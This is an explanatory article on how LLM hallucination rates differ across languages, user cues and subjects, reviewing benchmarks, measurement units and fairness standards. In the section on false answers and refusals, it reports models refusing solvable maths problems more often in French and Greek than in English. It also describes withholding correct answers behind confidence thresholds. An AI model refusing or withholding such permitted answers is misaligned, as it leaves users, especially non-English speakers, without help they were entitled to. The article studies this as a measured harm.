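# Unequal hallucination in large language models across languages, user groups and subjects

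## What it means for hallucination to be uneven

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually write fluently but sometimes state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucination is uneven in that the same model can be right about a fact in one language and wrong about it in another, and its error rate can also change with the subject of the question and with clues about who is asking.

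*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, knew that the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey interviewed women aged 15 to 49. All eight answered correctly in English, seven in Nigerian Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá, even though the fact was the same in every language and the answer is only two numbers. The researchers printed this item because it mirrors their average result, so its pattern is neater than most.

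The tally doesn't show whether the other four models gave wrong numbers in Yorùbá, refused to answer or left the reply blank, because the grader, Claude Opus 5, had instructions to mark all three as incorrect. A Yorùbá speaker who reads "I don't know" is left without an answer, while one who reads "18 to 45" may believe a wrong one.

### Hallucination, abstention and resources

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by a source the user supplied. An abstention is a reply in which the model doesn't answer, either because it is unsure or because it refuses. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs that are hallucinations. A gap is the difference in a rate between two languages, user groups or subjects.

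Definitions of hallucination vary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a dictionary definition, "plausible but false or misleading", and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (2025) is narrower. It compares a model's output with its training data or the text in the prompt, so it doesn't count a statement that has gone out of date since training, even though an old voting deadline is as bad for the person asking as an invented one. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages, is broader. It counts any reply in the wrong language as a hallucination, so a correct answer in English to a Hindi question raises the Hindi rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Two audits of the same replies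 could therefore report different gaps just because they define hallucination differently.

High-resource languages have a lot of digital text available for training, and low-resource languages have little. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Afolabi and colleagues count between ten and a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Pidgin than in high-resource languages with as many speakers. There is no agreed cut-off between the two groups. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) classes Turkish, Thai and Ukrainian as low-resource, along with Swahili and Nepali, though this would surprise most people who work on Yorùbá.

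### Language, asker and subject

A gap in hallucination rates can come from the language of the question, the apparent identity of the user, or the subject, and the three are hard to separate in ordinary use. Someone who writes in Yorùbá is more likely than most people to be asking about Nigeria, and the language is also evidence about who the writer is.

Afolabi and colleagues separated the effects of language and subject by asking the same 100 questions about official statistics in five languages and about three countries (Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States), for a total of 1,500 items per model. In English, the models averaged about 50% right on the British and American figures and 20% on the Nigerian ones. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by a further 9 points. For these statistics, the subject mattered much more than the language. Comparing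 only English questions about Britain with Yorùbá questions about Nigeria would have shown a gap of 38 points, but not how much of it was due to language and how much to subject.

User cues, such as a stated biography, a name, a dialect or a writing style, give the model information about who is asking. Auditors can isolate the effect of a cue, or of the language used, with paired prompts that are otherwise identical. For example, an auditor might ask about a drug dose twice, once after a line claiming that the writer is a pharmacist and once after a line about leaving school at fourteen. The right dose for a given patient is the same in both cases, so if the error rate differs over many such pairs, the cue is responsible.

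Models sometimes do better in another language than in English. Aggarwal and colleagues found that several models of the Llama 3 generation could name the artist Rashed Al Shashai's country, Saudi Arabia, when asked in Arabic, but not in English, Hindi or Swahili. Some measures miss such cases. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and reports the share it also judges correctly in another language. That is a fair way to describe what a user loses by leaving English, but it excludes facts the model can recall only in another language.

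### False answers, refusals and uncaught errors

More false answers is the most obvious harm, and the easiest to confuse with related harms. *SWORD* (2026) had models judge true and distorted statements in eight languages. It counted "unsure" replies separately, which was the only way to tell how much of the gap between languages came from wrong judgements. For some of the models, fewer than one in 500 replies were "unsure", so wrong judgements accounted for the entire gap.

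Refusal rates can differ between languages even where rates of false answers do not. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, with a prompt alerting them to the unsolvable kind. The models with broad multilingual training caught the unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they refused solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English. Correct answers can also be withheld unequally when software passes low-confidence answers to a human. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on sorting requests to a digital assistant ("what's the time", "play music"), not on answering factual questions. With one confidence threshold for every language, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had the right answer but fell short of the threshold on 22%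 of English requests and 32% of Swahili ones.

Hallucination can also be uneven in how often errors are caught. A false answer does less damage if the reader can follow a link, a colleague who reads the language reviews it, or a detector (a method that flags which outputs are probably hallucinations) picks it up. All of these safeguards can be scarcer outside English. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with leading questions about disputed election claims. About 3% of the English replies had no linked source, compared with one in six of the Spanish replies. A reply without a link may still be true, but the reader has no source to check it against.

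The same study found a harm that fits none of these headings. On plain questions about how to vote, Spanish replies more often got the core answer right but left out a deadline or an exception the voter needed. Every statement in such a reply may be true, so a count of hallucinations would miss the problem.

### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Suppose an auditor puts the same 100 questions to a model in two languages and gets these results.

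| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 55 |
| Wrong per question | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong per attempted answer | 22% | 33% |
| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | 67% | 21% |

B looks better by the rate per question, worse by the rate per attempted answer, and far better by the last rate. All these figures are correct, but they have different denominators (100 and 100, then 90 and 45, then 30 and 70).

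The rate per question measures how often someone who asks a question gets a false answer. It equals the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses this identity to show that a model with a fixed stock of knowledge must hallucinate more as it answers more questions. B's 15% is therefore low mainly because the model attempts only 45 questions. The rate per attempted answer leaves abstentions out of the denominator, as *KGHaluBench* (2026) does for its broadest measure. This rate matters to someone who already has an answer and is deciding whether to believe it.

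*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the remaining rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. This rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it can make a model that knows little look good. On the paper's 6,000 English questions, GPT-5 was right 39% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku was right 16% of the time and had a rate of 26%. Haiku's rate was about a third of GPT-5's because it answered less often. The percentages imply that, leaving partly correct answers aside, a little over half of the answers each model gave were wrong.

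Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which would give A a score of 50 and B a score of 15. This treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, but an auditor can choose a different weight. If a wrong answer cancels *w* right ones, A scores 70 − 20*w* and B scores 30 − 15*w*, and the two are equal at *w* = 8. B's speakers therefore get the better service only if one wrong answer does more harm than eight right answers do good. That may be a reasonable assumption for questions about drug interactions, though it is absurd for film trivia.

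Hallucination in long answers has to be measured in a unit smaller than the whole answer, such as the claim. For example, a model might write a biography with 20 claims in one language, 2 of them false, and a biography with 5 claims in another, 1 of them false. Both biographies contain a false claim, so the hallucination rate per answer is 100% in both languages. The rate per claim is 10% in the first language and 20% in the second, although a reader of the first biography sees twice as many false claims.

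Tokens, the fragments of text that models process, are smaller still, and counting false ones raises two further problems. First, people disagree about which words are false. *Ask a Local* (2025) discusses an answer about the swimmer Petra van Staveren that misspells her surname, gives her silver instead of gold, and places her win in Beijing in 2008 instead of Los Angeles in 1984. One annotator might mark a single word and another the whole answer. Second, languages break into tokens differently. African languages take more tokens than English for the same text, as Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, so a rate per token partly reflects how the software splits words.

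### Standards of fairness and where they conflict

After choosing a unit, an auditor must also decide what counts as fair. The options are equal error rates, equal coverage at equal risk, and a minimum standard for the worst-served group. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table below shows how some changes a developer might make affect results for languages A and B. Counts are in the order right / wrong / abstained, and each pair of percentages gives A first, then B.

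| | A | B | Wrong per question | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 / 20 / 10 | 30 / 15 / 55 | 20%, 15% | 22%, 33% | 90%, 45% |
| B guesses more | 70 / 20 / 10 | 30 / 20 / 50 | 20%, 20% | 22%, 40% | 90%, 50% |
| B answers less | 70 / 20 / 10 | 28 / 8 / 64 | 20%, 8% | 22%, 22% | 90%, 36% |
| A also answers less | 28 / 8 / 64 | 28 / 8 / 64 | 8%, 8% | 22%, 22% | 36%, 36% |
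| B improves | 70 / 20 / 10 | 55 / 15 / 30 | 20%, 15% | 22%, 21% | 90%, 70% |

Equal error rates have the most obvious appeal. Nobody should get more false answers because of the language they speak, and anyone with a tally of marked answers can check whether the rates are equal. But the second row makes the error rates per question equal by adding five false answers in B, which helps no one.

When groups differ in their underlying rates, an imperfect predictor cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. Suppose a filter lets through 90% of a model's right draft answers and 30% of its wrong ones in every language. In a language where 80 of 100 drafts are right, users receive 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 8% of what they receive is wrong. In a language where only 40 are right, they receive 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 33% is wrong. *Fairness in Criminal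 Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) credits the general result to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) states the same condition for calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) would give up equal error rates, arguing that equality of false positive rates (here, the share of wrong drafts that get through) does not track fairness at all.

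Equal coverage at equal risk requires that the answers people receive in B be as trustworthy as those in A, and that the system answer as large a share of questions at that level of trust. Its advantage is that it counts false answers and refusals together, so a developer cannot hide one by trading it for the other. The auditor raises the confidence threshold in B until risk falls to A's 22%. In the third row, this removes 7 wrong answers and 2 right ones, leaving coverage at 36% in B against 90% in A. Grimbly proposes essentially this measure, defined as the largest share of questions a model can answer in a language without exceeding its English error rate. Yao and colleagues instead gave each language its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error target, and English coverage still exceeded the average of 50 other languages by 17 to 19 percentage points.

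In the third row, equalising risk has widened the gap on the first standard, wrong answers per question. The rates were 20% and 15%, and are now 20% and 8%.

Having models abstain more often can also widen the gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let image and text classifiers skip the cases they were least sure of. On one task, skipping half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so both groups gained but the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. Small subgroups can fare especially badly under confidence-based abstention, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026). The effect is avoidable in principle. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, built a method that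 enforces fairness and abstention limits together, and found that moderate abstention could remove the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

The fourth row shows the problem with aiming only for equality. The developer withholds 54 of A's 90 answers at random, which makes the two languages match on every measure in the table. A's speakers lose 42 right answers without any benefit to B's speakers. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it can rarely be justified in practice. They propose minimum acceptable thresholds instead, so that developers have to improve results for the worst-served group.

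A floor of 50 right answers per 100 questions, with a risk of no more than 25%, would give different results from either equality standard. At the start, A passes and B fails on both counts. After the levelling down, both languages fail. In the last row both pass, and B's speakers get 25 more right answers than at the start. But coverage is still 20 points apart at nearly the same risk, and B's speakers could reasonably ask why that should satisfy them. The floor needs both of its parts, because judging by wrong answers per question alone would make A the worst-served language at the start.

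Someone also has to decide what error rate is acceptable. If the questions concern drug doses, 22% wrong is too many in any language, and improving B to match A would still leave both unsafe.

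## How far hallucination rates differ between languages

Studies that let models write freely, without web search, disagree about whether hallucination is more common in low-resource languages. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, found that it is. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no relation between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of digital text in that language. Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams measured hallucination. One counted claims and the other counted tokens, which are the two main methods for long answers. Both teams tested open models (ones that anyone can download) from 2024, so neither result describes the best models of 2026.

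### Checking biographies claim by claim

Chataigner and colleagues asked models for biographies and scored them with FActScore, a measure that other researchers had built for English. The scoring has four steps:

1. A second language model, the grader, splits the biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" gives two.
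2. For each fact, software finds the relevant passage in Wikipedia, and the grader answers "True or False?" after reading it.
3. The score is the share of facts that the passages support.
4. A penalty lowers the score of very short biographies.

As a formula:

*F* = *p* × *s* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of atomic facts, *s* is the number that Wikipedia supports, and *p* is the length penalty. Without a penalty, a model could score 100% by stating a single fact it was sure of. Biographies with more than ten facts have *p* = 1. For shorter ones, the paper gives *p* = exp((1 − γ)/*n*), with γ = 10, which would cut the score of a ten-fact biography by 59% but not reduce the score of an eleven-fact one. This is probably a typo, because the original FActScore uses exp(1 − γ/*n*), which equals 1 at ten facts and falls to 0.37 at five.

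The team chose 485 people who have Wikipedia articles in all 19 languages tested, so the sample is made up of famous people, and American citizens are heavily over-represented. The six models were a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2, with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each model wrote three biographies of each person in each language from prompts in that language, and three more from English prompts that ended with an instruction such as "in French". This produced about 330,000 biographies, before the team discarded some.

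The table gives the average score in each set-up. "Local" means the language of the biography.

| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, local Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource (5) | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource (8) | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource (5) | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

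In all three set-ups, scores were lower for languages with fewer resources. Chataigner and colleagues thought the middle set-up the most suitable, since it keeps the prompt in the user's language and checks every answer against the same encyclopedia. On that measure, Wikipedia did not support about 28% of claims in English and 52% in the low-resource group (Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese). The low-resource biographies were also much shorter, with an average of 34 claims against 82 in English, so they contained fewer unsupported claims (roughly 18 each, against 23) despite the higher rate.

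The team used only the summaries of Wikipedia articles, so a claim marked as unsupported could still be a true detail from further down the page.

The grader, Mistral-7B-Instruct, also made mistakes. When the team checked English Wikipedia's summaries against themselves, the score should have been 100%, but it was typically between 90% and 100%. Summaries from other Wikipedias, translated into English, scored much lower against the English ones, even though no model had made up any of the text. Wikipedias differ in what they include, which probably explains much of the drop in the last column, where each language was checked against a different Wikipedia. Japanese and Chinese fell well below the other high-resource languages only in that column.

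Before grading, the team discarded biographies that were in the wrong language or had fewer than 20 distinct words, which removed between 5% and 29% of the output depending on the model and prompt. Models rarely managed to write in Malay or Javanese, so the scores for those two languages cover only the few successful attempts and exclude cases where a model answered in another language.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. With local prompts and English Wikipedia, Llama 3 70B scored about the same in English (66.7%) as in the low-resource group (67.4%), while Llama 3 8B's score fell from 70.5% to 54.3% and Aya 23 8B's from 70.2% to 28.4%. Neither Aya's developer nor Meta lists any of the five low-resource languages as supported, so official support can't fully explain these differences. Even Llama 3 70B gave only about half as many facts in the low-resource languages as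 in English (48 against 92).

### Estimating the share of hallucinated tokens

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues covered 30 languages and a much wider range of topics. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from 25,685 Wikipedia articles, each in the language of its article. Eleven open models from six families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered them. The team retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to check each answer against the article and mark every token as hallucinated or sound.

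Detectors miss some errors and raise false alarms, so the team corrected the count:

hallucination rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*) × 100%

*H* is the number of tokens the detector flagged and *N* is the total number of tokens. *P* is precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and *R* is recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 500 tokens out of 10,000, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. Then 400 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. These are half of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 800 and the hallucination rate is 8%.

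The team estimated *P* and *R* using answers with known errors. GPT-4 wrote answers to 300 prompts in each language and then inserted errors into them. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, paid annotators also marked the errors by hand.

Averaged over all 30 languages, the models hallucinated 7% to 12% of tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 models had the lowest rates. Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.81%. Rates did not correlate with the size of a language's Wikipedia or with its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the rate barely correlated with length (*r* = −0.05).

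The team also found that models that officially support more languages hallucinated more (*r* = 0.88, *p* = 0.049). This is weak evidence because a correlation of 0.88 has that *p*-value when there are only five data points, so one more model family could overturn the result. The models also differ in more than language support. Gemma 2, counted as supporting only English, differs in many other ways from EuroLLM, counted as supporting 35 languages.

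Much of the gap between the Hebrew and Sindhi rates comes from the correction for detector errors. On the Hebrew test data, the detector had a precision of 83% but a recall of only 33%, so the formula multiplies the number of flagged tokens by about 2.5. In Sindhi, the precision was 82% and the recall 69%, which gives a multiplier of about 1.2. Reversing the correction suggests that the detector flagged about 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi ones. Hebrew's rate is therefore about 1.4 times Sindhi's before the correction and nearly three times after it. A detector that misses two-thirds of errors needs a large correction, but the accuracy of the Hebrew figure then depends on a recall estimate based on errors that GPT-4 made up.

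Human annotation shows how large the errors in such estimates can be. The German multiplier is 1.04 with GPT-4's marks and 0.79 with the annotators', while the Turkish multiplier rises from 1.07 to 1.19. If the detector flagged the same share of tokens in both languages, their estimated hallucination rates would be about equal using GPT-4's marks, but the Turkish rate would be 50% higher using the annotators'.

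Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend the synthetic data by citing a strong correlation (*r* = 0.83) between the two sets of estimates across three models and these five languages. But both sets start from the same counts of flagged tokens, so they would correlate somewhat even if the corrections were poor. All five languages are also high-resource, so the correction is untested on lower-resource languages, where it matters most.

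### Answering from a supplied passage

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, introduced the MultiWikiQHalluA dataset and found the pattern that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did not. The MultiWikiQHalluA test is easier in one respect, because the model receives a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The test counts anything in the reply that the passage does not support as a hallucination, so it measures how well the model reads the passage more than what it remembers.

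The researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers into plausible false ones and mark the changes. They trained a small detector for each language on both versions, then ran the detectors on replies from five models. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of tokens flagged, and the second is the share of answers with at least one flagged token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
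|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3%, 7% | 9%, 17% | 17%, 52% | 36%, 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1%, 2% | 3%, 4% | 8%, 12% | 17%, 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2%, 3% | 5%, 6% | 8%, 13% | 20%, 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen 32B | 1%, 1% | 5%, 6% | 7%, 9% | 18%, 18% |
| Cogito-Llama 70B | 2%, 3% | 5%, 6% | 7%, 8% | 15%, 19% |

Icelandic was worst for every model on both measures. These are raw counts, not corrected for the detectors' mistakes, and Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate them, especially in lower-resource languages. For example, a detector might catch 80% of hallucinated tokens in both English and Icelandic, but wrongly flag 1% of sound tokens in English and 15% in Icelandic. If the true hallucination rate were 2% in both languages, it would report 2.6% in English and 16% in Icelandic, which is close to the table's figures for the largest model.

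The detector may wrongly flag some correct Icelandic answers as hallucinations. The correct answers in the training data appear word for word in the passage, but Icelandic nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a correct reply may not match the passage exactly. Thoresen and Smart give test scores only for the Danish and German detectors. Those two were almost equally accurate (90% and 89% of tokens), so detector error is less likely to explain the difference between Danish and German than to explain the Icelandic result.

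*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) also tested reading, in a more tightly controlled way. Five models answered the same questions about the same passages, and only the language of the passage changed. Answer quality scores were 0.078 lower, or about 17%, when the passages weren't in English. When the comparison was with Portuguese instead, the gap was only 0.016. The two figures average over languages differently, but they suggest that much of the loss comes from switching from English to any other language, and less from switching to a language with fewer resources than Portuguese. The scores don't measure hallucination alone, since an incomplete answer can also lower them.

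### Why the studies disagree

The two studies differ most obviously in their questions. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues based their Sindhi questions on Sindhi Wikipedia and their Hebrew questions on Hebrew Wikipedia, so their questions differ in subject as well as language.

How local the questions are can matter a great deal. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option exam questions from 86 countries, giving each question in its original language and in English translation. On questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B was 10 points less accurate in the original language. On questions about local matters that mostly local sources document, it was equally accurate in both (45.3% and 45.6%). A test made up of local questions can therefore miss a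 weakness in the language that universal questions would reveal. But local questions are also harder in general, which can make a model look weaker in the language than it is. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing how local the Sindhi questions were compared with the Hebrew ones.

The studies also cover different ranges of languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 wrote them too badly to produce test data. Their 30 languages include only one of the five low-resource languages in Chataigner and colleagues' study, Malay. If hallucination rises mainly in the languages with the fewest resources, a study that leaves those out will find little correlation between resources and hallucination.

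The choice of unit probably explains less. Thoresen and Smart counted both tokens and answers, and Icelandic had the highest hallucination rate either way. The unit affected the size of the gaps, though. For the smallest model, the Icelandic rate was twice the Danish one by tokens but only slightly higher by answers (60% and 52%).

Thoresen and Smart suggest that token rates may be too high in low-resource languages because software splits their words into more pieces. But splitting adds to both the flagged tokens and the total, so it could raise or lower the rate. It more clearly raises the share of answers with at least one flagged token. If every token in a correct answer has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an answer of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of containing one, and the same answer split into 40 tokens has a 33% chance.

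Answer length doesn't seem to explain the gap Chataigner and colleagues found either. A shorter answer can leave out the facts the model is most likely to get wrong, which should raise its score, but the biographies in low-resource languages were shorter and still scored worse. The length penalty may have widened the gap for the Aya models, because their low-resource biographies averaged only about 20 facts and some must have had ten or fewer.

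The use of synthetic errors is a larger problem, and it affects both studies that used detectors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' detector was much better at finding errors that GPT-4 had inserted and labelled than errors that people had marked. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 89.5 to 65.0 in German and from 82.5 to 61.6 in Arabic. Thoresen and Smart tested their detectors only on synthetic errors, so it is unknown how far their scores would fall on errors marked by people.

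The correction formula has another problem, because a detector's precision depends on how common errors are. GPT-4 put almost 42,000 errors into about 9,000 test passages, or between four and five per passage, and was told to keep each passage to three to five sentences. Ordinary answers contain far fewer errors, so a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms, and its precision is lower than the test suggests.

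A hypothetical detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones in every language. Its precision is 87% on test data where 30% of tokens are hallucinated. It is then used on two languages with true hallucination rates of 5% and 15%.

| | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 15% |
| Flagged tokens | 8.75% | 16.25% |
| Rate from the formula | 9.5% | 17.7% |

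The formula overstates both rates and shrinks a threefold difference to less than twofold. It would also shrink a real gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, which makes a correlation with resources harder to find. A correction that uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision would avoid this.

Chataigner and colleagues have the better evidence on whether models hallucinate more in low-resource languages. They used the same questions in every language, checked the answers against one encyclopedia, and included languages with very little text. The size of the gap they found is less certain, because they relied on GPT-4 for translation and on a grader they had validated only in English. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation, but this may only be because their estimates were too noisy to show one.

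Another test with identical items also found a gap, at least between English and other languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* asked eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters to judge 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. English led the other languages by a modest 0.046 on average, but by a substantial 0.116 and 0.130 on the two smallest models.

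### Current frontier models

For the most capable models of 2026, the gap between languages has almost disappeared on translated exams. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge available in 42 languages. Its figures below are each model's score as a percentage of its own English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yorùbá |
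|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The remaining gap depends heavily on which model people can afford. Haiku, the smallest of the four, loses 13% of its score in Yorùbá, while Fable loses 1.5%.

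Ratios like these make the difference in errors look small. A model that scored 90% in English and 87% of that in Yorùbá would score 78% in Yorùbá, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. The scores also come from the models' highest setting for reasoning length, which many everyday uses won't match.

More importantly, these figures are not hallucination rates, because a multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among the options and can't show what a model makes up when it has to write its own. Global-MMLU also has the American slant of the English test it translates. Results for Yorùbá are very different on questions about poorly documented facts. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, models from 2026 already had low accuracy on Nigerian statistics in English, and it fell by almost half when the questions were in Yorùbá.

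Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, could fill this gap. Anthropic's cards have begun to cover languages, but mostly through exams. The February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the first in which Anthropic assessed the difference in accuracy between English and low-resource languages.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview goes further and reports a test of hallucination itself, using ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages when Google built the dataset, and Google translated it into the other 11. To answer a translated question, a model has to use a fact it learned in another language. Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, so wrong guesses lowered a model's score. But the text of the card doesn't break down the results by language, and all 12 languages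 have a good deal of digital text, even Hebrew, Hindi and Indonesian, which have among the least.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has less on differences between languages. Its section on factual hallucination uses only AA-Omniscience, whose questions are in English. The card also reports averages of 94.0% on Global-MMLU over 42 languages and 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. An average over 42 languages can stay high even if scores in one or two are low.

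The exam questions that Romanou and colleagues published in November 2026 cover far more languages (91) and allow a comparison between generations of models. The table shows accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English translation, so a negative number means the model did better in English. "Universal" questions have the same answer everywhere, and "local" questions concern matters documented mainly in local sources.

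| Model | All questions | Universal | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +8.5 | +5.6 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.3 | +1.0 | +6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −1.2 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.8 | −4.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.8 | −4.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −3.4 | −7.3 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.3 | −16.3 | −5.9 |

The top frontier models did better in the original language, while most open models did better in English. Part of the frontier models' advantage in the original language may come from flaws in the English translations, which GPT-5.5 produced. Gemini did almost 6 points better in the original language even on universal questions, which is hard to explain otherwise. The extra advantage on local questions is more likely to be real, although translation can also lose more when a question depends on a local term.

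A smaller gap between languages doesn't always mean higher accuracy in the original languages. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, accuracy in the original languages rose from 59.9% to 67.3%. From Qwen 3 32B to Qwen 3.5 27B, the English lead shrank from 3.4 points to 0.8 because the newer, slightly smaller model did worse in English, while accuracy in the original languages stayed at about 58%.

Some of the gaps in older results came from errors in the benchmarks. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined a multilingual set of mathematics problems on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 97.6% in English, 94.4% in Swahili and only 82.4% in French, even though French has far more training text than Swahili. The researchers corrected errors in the test data and fixed the rule that picks the final answer out of a reply. French rose to 98.8%, Swahili to 99.2% and English to 99.6%. Either correction alone would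 have left French at about 91%. Results on mathematics problems are weak evidence about factual recall, but bad translations and failed answer extraction can produce false gaps in any benchmark that relies on translation or answer extraction.

On exam questions, the gap between languages has narrowed, and for the best models it is close to zero or reversed. There is too little evidence to tell whether the same is true of hallucination in free text. None of the results for 2026 models comes from a test like Chataigner and colleagues', which asked the same open-ended questions in high-resource and low-resource languages and counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. Afolabi and colleagues' test is the closest, but it did not count abstentions separately, so it doesn't show how much of the loss in Yorùbá was hallucination.

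## Why a model knows less in some languages

A model can fail on a question in Yorùbá because it never learned the fact in training, or because it learned the fact from English text and cannot retrieve it when asked in Yorùbá. A better prompt can help only if the model has already learned the fact. Researchers also point to how text is split into tokens, limited model capacity, and post-training done mostly in English. Most of the experiments that can prove a cause used small models, while the evidence from large models is mainly correlational.

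### Facts that appear too rarely

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a mathematical argument that base models must get a certain share of arbitrary facts wrong. Base models have gone through pretraining (learning to predict a huge body of text) but not post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. Arbitrary facts are those that follow no pattern. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if it never read the date, it can only guess.

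The paper estimates how often this happens by counting facts that appear only once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once. Turing's method estimates that the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet in the log. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that birthday, about 20% of future questions will concern birthdays the text never gave. The model may have memorised the birthdays mentioned once, but counting them helps estimate how much is missing from the text.

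The bound is:

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *err* is the share of replies that are false when questions come in the same mix as in training. *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that answer a question that no other example answers. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays. *δ* measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives replies to which it assigns a probability above 1/*E* with how often those replies appear in the training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large because the training text does state birthdays. The paper shows that ordinary pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero.

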